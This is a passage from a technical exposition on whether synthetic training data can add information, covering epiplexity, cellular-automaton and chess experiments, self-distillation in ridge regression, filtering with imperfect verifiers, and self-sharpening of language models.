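S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure worth learning, and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable. For a million coin flips, the best program gives heads and tails equal probability, so S_T is tiny and H_T is about a million bits. For a million alternating zeros and ones, both are tiny. English text has a large S_T, because a long program that captures grammar and common knowledge shortens the encoding of the text by more bits than the program itself takes up. The older measure of usable information described earlier shows how well a limited learner can predict the data, while epiplexity measures how much the learner has to learn to predict them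 that well.

Pseudorandom generators show that computation can increase these quantities. Such a generator G stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin flips. Cryptographers believe that these generators exist but have not proved it. If G is one, Finzi and colleagues show that for polynomial-time learners

H_Poly(G(seed)) > n − 2 − nε and S_Poly(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε,

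where c is a constant and ε is a negligibly small chance of telling the output from coin flips. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output a million. The Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because an unlimited reader could try every seed. To a fast but limited reader, the output contains nearly a million bits of randomness.

But this increase is in noise, from which a student learns nothing. The proven results about structure are much weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, a rate far slower than the one they estimate for real text. The evidence that computation creates a lot of learnable structure comes from experiments.

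### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. Counting a network's parameters would overstate what it has learned, since a huge network that has barely trained contains little. They count what training absorbed. At step i, the network P_i meets a new example Z_i, and they compare its loss on that example with the loss of the final network P_M:

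S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)].

This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The area is small for random data, because the loss stays flat, and for trivial data, because the loss drops immediately.

Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for the area from scaling laws. With their figures for text and plentiful computing power, the formula gives about 11 gigabytes of structure in a trillion tokens. That is about 3% of the total information, and the rest is unpredictable detail.

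The estimate is heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference is not itself a bound. The argument also implies that a program of roughly this length exists, but not that it runs within the time limit. A more rigorous method trains a student on samples from a teacher network and adds up the KL divergence between the two at each step, which yields an actual code with a known running time. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long as the heuristic one. The loss-curve figures are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly. Both results depend on the network and the training settings. *TabMF* (2026), which applies a loss-based estimate to tables of data, warns that its scores are specific to one learner and one protocol.

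### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the last row from the first. They measured both quantities for 100 million tokens of output. The first row determines the last, so the Shannon entropy of the last row given the first is zero under every rule.

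Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the row is the original shifted by 48 places. The models learned this almost at once. Rule 30 is chaotic, and the models' loss on it never fell. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and the loss on it kept falling slowly as the models used more computation.

| Data | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
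|---|---|---|---|
| n coin flips | n bits | About n bits | Tiny |
| n pseudorandom bits from a k-bit seed | At most k bits | About n bits | Tiny |
| Rule 15, last row given the first | 0 | Low | Low |
| Rule 30, last row given the first | 0 | Near the maximum | Almost none |
| Rule 54, last row given the first | 0 | Medium | High |

The three programs that generated the data are almost identical and take equally long to run, so the amount of computation used to produce a synthetic dataset is a poor guide to how much a student model can learn from it.

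The same simulated data can be rich for one learner and nearly worthless for another, depending partly on the learner's own computation. In a further experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out 16 rows along the way. Applying the rule repeatedly needs only a short program but a lot of computation. With a small compute budget, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose with the budget as the models apparently learned more about how the patterns move and collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models did better and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these models had found the simple rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly notes that the epiplexity of a market simulator's output can collapse if the learner is given the code.

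### Why useful transformations are hard to reverse

Replacing every letter of a text with the next letter of the alphabet creates almost nothing new to learn. A student can undo the change with a short program and then use what it had already learned about the original. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that if a short, fast program f turns the output back into the input, then S_T + H_T for the output exceeds the input's total by at most |f| plus a constant, once the time limit allows for running f. They conclude that anyone who wants synthetic data to contain something new should avoid transformations with simple, efficient inverses.

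The condition is necessary but far from sufficient. Rule 30 is believed to be hard to reverse, yet it produced only noise. Similarly, the prime-number program gives the student the factors of particular numbers, but if no fast factoring method exists, the student can't learn one from the examples.

When a fast method does exist, a student may learn more than the program that wrote the data contained. In an example that Finzi and colleagues borrow from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and invent clues to fit, but a reader who predicts the name must reason back from the clues. The researchers tested the idea with a program that draws random sequences of eight symbols from a table of transition probabilities. The model received the sequence and only part of the table. It learned to look up the visible probabilities and estimate the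 hidden ones from the sequence, although the program only looked them up. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

The order of the data can have a similar effect. Finzi and colleagues wrote chess games from the website Lichess in two ways, with the moves before the final position or after it. Both versions contain the same Shannon information, but working out the position from the moves is routine, while reconstructing the moves from the position is hard. The position-first data had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity when enough computation was available, but the difference disappeared when there was little.

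They then fine-tuned a model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two other tasks. The models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the position-first model was more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a richer internal picture of the board. A simpler possibility is that the position-first model had already practised starting from a written position, as the judging task also requires. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

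### Does higher epiplexity make better training data?

Finzi and colleagues expect data with more structure to teach skills that carry over to other tasks. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, call this hypothesis "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026). They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of five collections of text and code. Models trained on higher-epiplexity collections scored better on average across seven tasks (r = 0.88, p = 0.05), but five data points are thin evidence. They also built a method that favours high-epiplexity sources during training. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy to 43.3%, from 42.2% with no selection and 42.8% with the best earlier method.

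Their test on synthetic data is harder to interpret. They trained the small language model GPT-2 on text from another copy of GPT-2, then fine-tuned it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Without the synthetic text, the average score was 73.9. With text from an unchanged copy it was 76.0, and with text from a copy rewarded for raising epiplexity it was 76.7. But the score was still 75.9 with text from a copy rewarded for being highly predictable, even though that text repeated itself constantly, so the amount of structure in the text can't explain most of the gain.

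One GLUE task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, accounts for about 1.8 of the 2.1 points gained from the unchanged copy's text. The original model's score on that task also varied widely between runs. Every student became worse at predicting natural text. Su and colleagues treat the GLUE results as preliminary.

In *PRECOCIAL*, a separate group (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) tested epiplexity on data with no natural language. They trained tiny networks on streams of abstract symbols printed by programs, then fine-tuned the networks on ordinary text or code. Across 26 programs, higher epiplexity was associated with lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (rank correlation −0.64), while the remaining unpredictability of the symbols showed no relationship with perplexity. Epiplexity was less accurate at ranking programs found by the same search. All but two of the 26 programs came from searches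 that used data from a target task, so their gains are not due to computation alone.

The two exceptions show that structure can also be irrelevant or harmful. Pretraining on data from a hand-written program lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.60 to 5.47 but raised it on Python code from 3.20 to 3.30. Data from a set of previously published generators raised perplexity on both. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity measures how much structure a model takes in, not whether a given task needs it. Even the best programs in *PRECOCIAL* mainly saved time, and their advantage shrank as fine-tuning continued.

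### Self-distillation as regularisation

A model can also benefit from training on its own output if training favours simple solutions, a preference called regularisation. Regularisation differs from sharpening, in which a model shifts probability towards answers it already scores highly.

Ridge regression makes the effect easy to calculate. It fits a line or plane to data while adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The training labels can be split into independent patterns, and the fit multiplies each pattern by

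s = d/(d + λ),

where d measures how strongly the inputs vary along that pattern. If a new model with the same penalty trains on the first model's predictions, it multiplies each pattern by s again. After t fits the factor is s^t, so strong patterns survive while weak ones fade. For a pattern of true size θ in labels with noise variance σ², the expected squared error is

(1 − s^t)²θ² + s^(2t)σ².

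The first term is the squared bias, the error from shrinking the true pattern. The second is the variance, the error from fitting noise. The table adds up the errors for two patterns when σ² = 1. The strong pattern has s = 0.99 and θ = 10, and the weak one has s = 0.5 and θ = 0.5.

| Number of fits | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
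| 3 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 1.98 |

One round of self-distillation cuts the error by about 8%, and further rounds undo the gain. Changing the penalty in a single fit cannot match this, since even the best value gives an error of 1.22. Self-distillation adds no information, because each round multiplies every pattern by a known number, and anyone with the exact predictions could reverse this by division.

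The improvement comes from the penalty's assumption that weak patterns are mostly noise. If the weak pattern's true size were 2 instead of 0.5, the second fit would raise the total error from 2.24 to 3.31. A designer who knows that the assumption suits the problem adds that information by choosing the method. In neural networks, the architecture, optimisation algorithm and length of training also affect which patterns are favoured, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

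### How far 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation can stretch

Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, measured a similar trade-off in chemistry. They wanted the statistics of a fluctuating energy difference in a molecule, including how quickly its values become uncorrelated. Simulating the molecule is slow, and halving the error of an average takes four times as many independent samples.

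A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, was trained on a single simulated trajectory of 0.1 nanoseconds. Measured against a reference based on 10 nanoseconds of simulation, statistics estimated from its synthetic trajectories were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation, or 2.5 to 5 times the training data. The range comes from four training runs with different random starting values. Beyond about 4 nanoseconds of synthetic data, the error stopped falling, whereas more real simulation kept reducing it.

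Huang and colleagues explain that the synthetic trajectories contain no information about the molecule beyond what was in the training data. The generator reduces variance by smoothing out some of the chance features of a short sample, but it adds bias through its own errors. Drawing more synthetic samples averages out the randomness of the draws. Some error remains however many samples are drawn, because of the generator's bias and the uncertainty it inherited from its short training trajectory.

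The result depends on whether the generator's built-in biases suit the data. A variational autoencoder trained on the same 0.1 nanoseconds of data reproduced the spread of values but not how they were related over time. Two networks trained to predict the next value tended to predict averages, so their trajectories varied too little. Huang and colleagues compared the generators against the 10-nanosecond reference, so their choice of generator drew on outside data. However, the diffusion model's settings worked about equally well on 14 other shapes of the molecule without adjustment.

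### Facts that computation cannot reach

Computation can reveal only what the starting information already determines. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, so the program AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself, without human games. No comparable rules determine facts such as who married whom, so a model with no information from which to infer them needs an outside source.

Finzi and colleagues raise the possibility that a large enough computer could in principle simulate the processes that produce natural data, so that synthetic data could replace all of it. But the simulation would need to start from the actual state of the world, which is a vast amount of information. Without that information, even a perfect simulator would show only what worlds with our physical laws are like, not what happened in ours.

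Su and colleagues' experiment includes a small-scale example of this limit. When they started both the generator and the student from random parameters instead of GPT-2's trained ones, training on the synthetic data left the average GLUE score essentially unchanged (0.3 points lower). Unlike the pretrained models, the random ones had not already learned from human text, so they had no knowledge of English that computation could build on.

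## Filtering with an outside verifier

An outside verifier can supply information that the generator lacks, even if it writes no answers itself. The simplest way to use one is rejection sampling, in which the student trains only on answers the verifier accepts. The student is often the generator itself, and developers can repeat the generating, checking and retraining with the improved model.

### Counting the bits in a filter

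Suppose one candidate in four is right and the generator has no idea which. The verdict of a perfect verifier then has an entropy of

h(1/4) = ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits.

This figure is an average over passes, which are rarer and carry 2 bits each, and failures, which carry about 0.42. It is also a maximum, because a verdict adds less information if the generator could partly predict it, and checking the same answer again adds none.

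The filter also changes the distribution that the student learns. If a share p of the answers pass, each accepted answer becomes 1/p times as likely as before, and the probability of every rejected answer drops to zero. The KL divergence between the filtered distribution and the original is therefore log₂(1/p). If one in four answers passes, this is log₂ 4 = 2 bits per prompt. It then takes four attempts on average to get one accepted answer, and the four verdicts carry about 3.2 bits in total. Of these, 2 bits come from the pass and 1.2 from the three failures, which rejection sampling discards.

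| Share of answers that pass | Bits per verdict | Attempts per accepted answer | KL shift in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The verifier's verdicts are most informative on problems that the generator solves about half the time. When the generator almost never solves a problem, training on one passing solution changes the student a lot, but getting that solution takes a hundred attempts.

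### Verdicts compared with reference answers

Li and colleagues argue that training on a reference answer can be less efficient than filtering by pass or fail when many answers are acceptable. Suppose a problem has 1,024 equally likely acceptable answers, and the model produces one of them a quarter of the time. Each acceptable answer then has a probability of 1 in 4,096, so the student has to move by log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits to reproduce a single reference answer reliably. Filtering requires only the 2 bits needed to be correct, while the other 10 select one acceptable answer from 1,024, which doesn't help with the task.

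The argument depends on the student already producing acceptable answers fairly often. If every attempt fails, the student learns almost nothing from the verifier's verdicts, while a reference answer gives it an example it would not have written.

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, compared training on human-written solutions with training on a model's own filtered solutions, using Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, they had only 374 training problems. Training on the human-written solutions raised first-try success on those problems from 22.7% to 92.5%, but success on new problems fell from 27.4% to 25.8%. Five rounds of training on the model's own solutions, keeping only those that passed the tests, raised success on the training problems to just 62.6%, but success on new problems rose to 32.0%. On the school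 mathematics problems of GSM8K, both methods reached about 37%, up from 22%. The comparison is not quite even, because the model trained for one round on the human solutions and five on the filtered ones.

### Good answers that a generator cannot pick out

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) used a task with exact answers to measure how much correct data a filter could select from a model's output. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of a 5×5 symmetric matrix, five numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as correct if its relative error was below 1%.

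With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, the model was right 20.2% of the time. Beam search with 50 candidates produced at least one right answer for 60.4% of the matrices. But the candidate the model rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than greedy decoding, so the extra candidates were useful only with a way to check them.

Feng and colleagues then trained new networks on matrices that the generator had labelled by greedy decoding. A student network trained on ten million unchecked examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on, performed worse than the generator. Keeping only the labels within the 1% tolerance nearly doubled accuracy. The generator gave one answer per matrix, so the student trained on the filtered data saw only matrices that the generator had solved, but it still learned to solve others.

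The result also depends on which model trains on the data. In another test, with a 2% tolerance and a million examples from 50-beam search, the generator improved from 66% to 74.1%, while a network trained from scratch reached 84.0%. A network that already scored 93% fell to 87.3%.

### How many errors a filter can tolerate

Real verifiers make mistakes, so Feng and colleagues worked out how many a student can absorb. Take a question with two possible labels, and let p now be the probability that the generator's label is wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Among all generated examples, a share (1 − p)φ are correct and survive the filter, and a share pψ are wrong and survive it. With unlimited data, the student learns the label that is in the majority. It therefore learns the right one if

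(1 − p)φ > pψ,

which rearranges to

p < p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

With no filter, φ and ψ are equal and p* is 50%. A perfect filter has ψ = 0 and a p* of 100%. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a p* of 75%. If 700 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it keeps 270 correct labels and 210 wrong ones, and the student learns to label correctly. If 800 are wrong, it keeps 180 correct and 240 wrong, and the student learns the reversed labels. Feng and colleagues prove for a family of linear classifiers that, in the limit of infinite data, accuracy drops from 100% to 0% when the share of wrong labels passes p*.

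Only the ratio of ψ to φ affects the threshold. A verifier that keeps 9% of correct labels and 3% of wrong ones also has a p* of 75%, but the generator has to write ten times as many examples to fill the same training set.

The 75% figure is not very impressive, because with two labels, anyone who knew that a generator was wrong 75% of the time could reverse its labels instead of filtering them, as with the faulty checker earlier. The formula is more interesting as a way to compare verifiers. In the eigenvalue task, Feng and colleagues tested verifiers that kept every right answer and a random share of the wrong ones. Student accuracy rose steadily with p*, and the student overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping roughly 54% of wrong answers.

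Feng and colleagues describe this turning point as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts. Yet a greedy accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%, so the formula predicted the break-even point only roughly, though it ranked the verifiers well. One likely reason is that wrong answers to an eigenvalue problem are spread across a vast number of possibilities instead of concentrated on one.

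### When the better writer is the worse selector

Feng and colleagues also tried a task without a clear right answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of the English part of XLSUM, a collection of about 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. They scored each summary with Rouge-1, which measures word overlap with the professional one.

A student trained on only the eighth of the generated summaries with the highest Rouge-1 scores outperformed one trained on every human summary in the collection. But selecting those generated summaries still required the human summary of every article.

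They then replaced the human summaries with a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than the generator and had information the generator lacked, because it had trained on the full collection. A student trained on the summaries with the lowest perplexity under Llama-3 did about as well as one trained on a random selection. Selecting by the perplexity of Llama-2, the generator itself, produced a student that did better than the generator.

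The measured values of p* matched this order. A selector's p* depends on its own accuracy, the generator's accuracy and how the two models' judgments are correlated. Llama-3's perplexity measures how closely a summary resembles what Llama-3 would have written, which seems to be a poor guide to which of Llama-2's summaries are good. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's perplexity picked out examples that were easy to learn. They attribute the student's gain to the articles, most of which the generator had not trained on, so the gain did not come purely from a model judging itself.

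A developer can estimate p* before any training, but needs a sample of reference answers to measure how often the verifier is right.

### Noise and bias

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, most of them in reinforcement learning. Different verifiers tend to make different kinds of errors. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, for instance because the key has "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Test suites for code err by accepting wrong answers. An automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Language models that act as judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers.

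One study in the survey measured the error rates of two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of math problems. The table applies those rates to a generator that answers correctly one time in four.

| Verifier | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Bits per verdict | Share of kept answers that are right | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.81 | 100% | 100% |
| Rule-based checker | 89.6% | 0% | 0.65 | 100% | 100% |
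| The 90%/30% verifier from the example | 90% | 30% | 0.21 | 50% | 75% |
| Language model as judge | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.15 | 45% | 71% |
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 0 | 25% | 50% |

The rule-based checker loses a fifth of the information because it rejects some correct answers. The judge loses more than four-fifths, mainly because it accepts wrong answers.

Error rates alone do not determine what happens over several rounds, though. Suppose the generator's wrong answers to a question come in ten equally common kinds. A noisy verifier keeps a random 30% of wrong answers, while a biased one always rejects seven kinds and always accepts the other three. Both keep a random 90% of right answers, so their error rates are identical on the generator's first batch. If the student reproduces the kept answers exactly and the loop repeats, the share of right answers changes as follows.

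| Round | Noisy verifier | Biased verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 47% |
| 3 | 90% | 45% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 28% |

The noisy verifier has a new 70% chance of rejecting each wrong answer in every round, so the errors eventually disappear. The biased verifier always accepts three kinds of wrong answer and rejects a tenth of the right answers each round, so those three kinds slowly replace the right answers. It accepts 30% of the wrong answers in the first round and 100% afterwards, because only those it cannot detect are left. Gupta and Joshi report a milder case from a real verifier, which rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one.

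Training experiments also support this. In one, researchers flipped the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model's MATH-500 score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also finds that noise mostly affects how fast a model learns, as long as the verdicts stay informative on balance. There are exceptions, such as a Llama model that collapsed with 30% of the verdicts flipped.

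*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted systematic errors in the checker for a set of simple tasks and found that the checker's overall error rate poorly predicted the outcome. In the worst case that Gupta and Joshi quote from it, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. These results come from reinforcement learning, in which the model drifts towards whatever earns a reward. Plain filtering pushes the model in the same direction, but less strongly.

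A verifier can pick up a bias by accident. Li and colleagues trained a judge to recognise correct solutions. The correct examples came from Gemini, which writes at length, and the incorrect ones from MiMo, which writes more briefly. The judge learned to reward length and style. Its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics, so reading it did not reveal the fault. Balancing the sources of correct and incorrect examples fixed the problem.

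### Where repeated filtering ends up

Yi, Liu and colleagues, in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the long-run effect of such a bias for linear regression. The student estimates a vector of true weights θ*. The verifier has its own idea of the weights, θ_c, and accepts an input x with label y if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where a smaller r makes it stricter and σ_c allows for ordinary noise in the labels. The verifier returns only yes or no and never reveals θ_c.

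The filter reduces noise at first but moves the student towards the verifier's estimate, θ_c, in the long run. A single round helps if the random error it removes exceeds the systematic error it adds when θ_c differs from θ*.

With each round, the expected squared distance between the student's weights and θ_c shrinks by a constant factor, apart from a sampling error that vanishes if the datasets keep growing. A stricter verifier only gets the student to θ_c faster. An unbiased verifier leads the student to the true weights, but one round is not enough, however large the dataset. A slightly biased verifier produces early gains that level off or partly reverse, and a badly biased one leaves the student worse than it started.

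Yi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image generation. They trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Their verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and the strongest version was trained on 60,000 real images. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic and retrained the autoencoder on them. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. After 40 rounds, the best retrained autoencoder reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained directly on the 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly.

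The student never trained on the verifier's 60,000 images, but its output came fairly close to the output of a model trained on them. The verifier's yes-or-no verdicts had passed much of what it learned from those images to the student. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the student stopped improving early or got worse.

Their language experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, to summarise news articles. In each round they kept the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched the human ones. The model's test score rose over the early rounds and then held steady through round 15. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value.

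### Spending labels on the hard cases

Filtering yields plenty of data on problems the model can already solve and none on those it always fails. After each round of filtering, Amin and colleagues' procedure therefore sends the prompts left without a correct answer to an outside labeller and mixes its responses, unchecked, into the training data. The labeller can be poor, as long as it answers some fixed share β of the prompts correctly, and it need not indicate which answers are correct.

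Their theorem states that the model's error falls below any target ε if the number of rounds is at least

ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1,

where α is the total weight of the labeller's responses in each round's training data. With a labeller that is right 10% of the time, a target error of 1% and α = 0.01, this comes to about 75 rounds. For 7,000 prompts, the procedure also needs about 175 samples per prompt in each round. The idea resembles boosting, a classic method that combines many weak classifiers by concentrating each new one on the examples its predecessors got wrong.

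The theorem assumes that the student fits its training data perfectly and that the check on the model's own answers never errs. The condition on β is the hardest to satisfy, because the labeller must still be right 10% of the time even when only the most difficult prompts remain.

In the experiments, the labeller was the original Gemma model. It had a fixed total number of attempts, so it made more attempts at each problem when fewer problems remained. The figures are for new GSM8K problems after five rounds.

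| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 21.9% |
| The model's own answers, unfiltered | 15.3% |
| Right answers only | 37.1% |
| Right answers plus labels for randomly chosen problems | 42.0% |
| Right answers plus labels for failed problems | 44.6% |

Most of the gain over plain filtering came from having the extra labels, and aiming them at the failures added 2.6 points. On new MBPP problems, the filtered and boosted variants all scored between 31.6% and 33.4%, and none was clearly best. Amin and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small for the differences to carry over.

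### Strictness and variety

Even with a perfect verifier, a developer must decide how close to the truth an answer must be to pass. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied this choice in linear regression. A model with d weights trained on n real examples typically makes errors of about √(d/n). It generates labels with added random noise of size s, and the verifier accepts labels within δ of the true value.

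The added noise is essential. If the model's prediction for an input is 1 too high and it adds no noise, every label it generates for that input is 1 too high. A strict verifier rejects them all, so the student gets no data that could correct the error. With enough noise, some labels land near the truth, and training on those corrects the model. With too little, the filter keeps mainly the inputs on which the model was already accurate, and the error stays at its original scale of d/n. With too much, the verifier accepts few labels, and those are noisier. The best noise level is in between. The noise level plays the same role as sampling temperature in a language model.

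When the noise is large enough and the whole model is updated, the error inherited from the original training falls from the scale of d/n to

(d/n)·(δ/s)⁴.

Halving δ then cuts this part of the error by a factor of about 16, provided enough labels still pass. The result changes if training updates only some of the weights, as many lightweight fine-tuning methods do. Errors in the frozen weights remain and disturb the updated ones, and a stricter threshold leaves fewer examples to average out the disturbance. As the verifier gets stricter, error therefore falls at first and then rises.

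Sheen and Zhou checked this on a model that predicts human ratings, from 0 to 5, of how similar two sentences are. They added noise to its predictions and kept those within a threshold distance of the human ratings. Test error was lowest at an intermediate threshold and an intermediate noise level. An intermediate threshold was also best when they updated all the weights, which the theory does not predict for a perfect verifier. They note that the human ratings are themselves noisy, so the verifier was not perfect.

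### What a filter cannot supply

Filtering makes accepted answers more likely, but it produces no training data for a prompt if the generator never writes a right answer to it. In Amin and colleagues' MBPP experiment, five rounds of plain filtering nearly tripled first-try success on the training problems, while the share of those problems that the model could solve within 32 tries went from 69.8% to 69.0%. Filtering made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but enabled it to solve almost no new ones. Adding the labels for failed problems raised the share to 84.0%.

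This limit applies to each prompt separately. The eigenvalue student shows that training on solved problems can teach a method that works on unsolved ones, so a later round may solve problems that an earlier one did not. How often this happens depends on how much the problems have in common, and the bit count does not predict it.

Filtering also tends to narrow the data by shifting the balance toward easier problems. If the generator solves an easy problem nine times in ten and a hard one once in ten, equal numbers of attempts yield nine accepted answers to the easy problem for every one to the hard problem. Developers can correct this by keeping the same number of answers per problem, much as Yi and colleagues kept the same share of images for each digit. Within a single problem, a pure correctness check preserves the proportions among right answers, so it need not make a common solution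 method more dominant.

Verifiers that keep only the highest-scoring answers narrow the data further, because they discard acceptable answers that score lower. In the MNIST experiment, the verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of digits that were harder for the generator to draw, even though the quota kept every digit represented. Yi and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, in the extreme case, repeated selection by a fixed score eventually leaves a model that produces only the highest-scoring outputs.

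## Models that judge their own output

Proof checkers, test suites and human labels cover only some tasks, and developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as a judge. Many training methods therefore have a model judge its own answers. These judgments come from the same parameters as the answers, so they can't give the model information about the task that it didn't already have. The model's score can still rise if judging brings out knowledge that ordinary sampling leaves unused.

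### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, built a theory of such gains. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model's probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highest. The score, or self-reward, can be a written verdict, a measure of confidence, or simply the log-probability of the whole answer:

r_self(y|x) = log π_base(y|x),

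where π_base is the model before sharpening. A fully sharpened model always gives y*(x), the answer with the highest self-reward.

Sharpening trains a model by rewarding it for giving its most probable answer. This can help because the model generates answers one token at a time, and picking the most probable token at each step, called greedy decoding, may not produce the most probable answer overall. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, with three equally likely endings after "A" and only one after "B". The answer starting with "B" has a probability of 40% and each of the others has 20%, yet greedy decoding starts with "A". Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in the worst case. Sharpening does the search once, during training, so that the model can later give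 the answer directly.

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to do this. In one, the model writes N answers to each prompt and then trains on the one with the highest self-reward. The other uses reinforcement learning to raise the self-reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. With log-probability as the reward, the ideal result is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

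If β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%, and a second round starting from these raises the top answer to 94%. The answers always stay in the same order, and if the second one is correct, its probability falls from 30% to 20% and then to 6%.

Sampling can find y* only if the model sometimes writes it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

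C_cov = E_x[1/π_base(y*(x)|x)],

which is the number of samples needed on average before y* first appears. If y* has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, C_cov is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, nearly all of it due to the harder half. To sharpen the model on all but a share ε of prompts, the best-of-N method needs a number of samples per prompt proportional to C_cov/ε, and a total proportional to C_cov/ε². In the worst case, no method that draws a fixed number of samples per prompt can do much better. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can get by with less coverage, under extra assumptions about the model.

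These theorems guarantee that the model will converge on the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Whether that answer is right depends on the model and the task. In tests on seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat greedy decoding. On MATH, a set of competition problems, right answers from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

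### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from its own verdicts. A generator f writes answers and a verifier g scores them. A weighting rule w turns each score u_g(x,y) into a weight, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The filtered distribution is

f_w(y|x) ∝ f(y|x)·w(u_g(x,y)),

and the generation-verification gap is

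gap(f,g) = J(f_w) − J(f),

where J is the average true quality of the answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and 70% of the answers it accepts are right, its gap is 10 points. The relative gap divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement, so if every prompt were like this, it would be 10/40, or 25%. Song and colleagues calculate the gap before any training. This separates the value of the verdicts from other sources of improvement, such as the new articles that helped when Llama-2 selected its own summaries.

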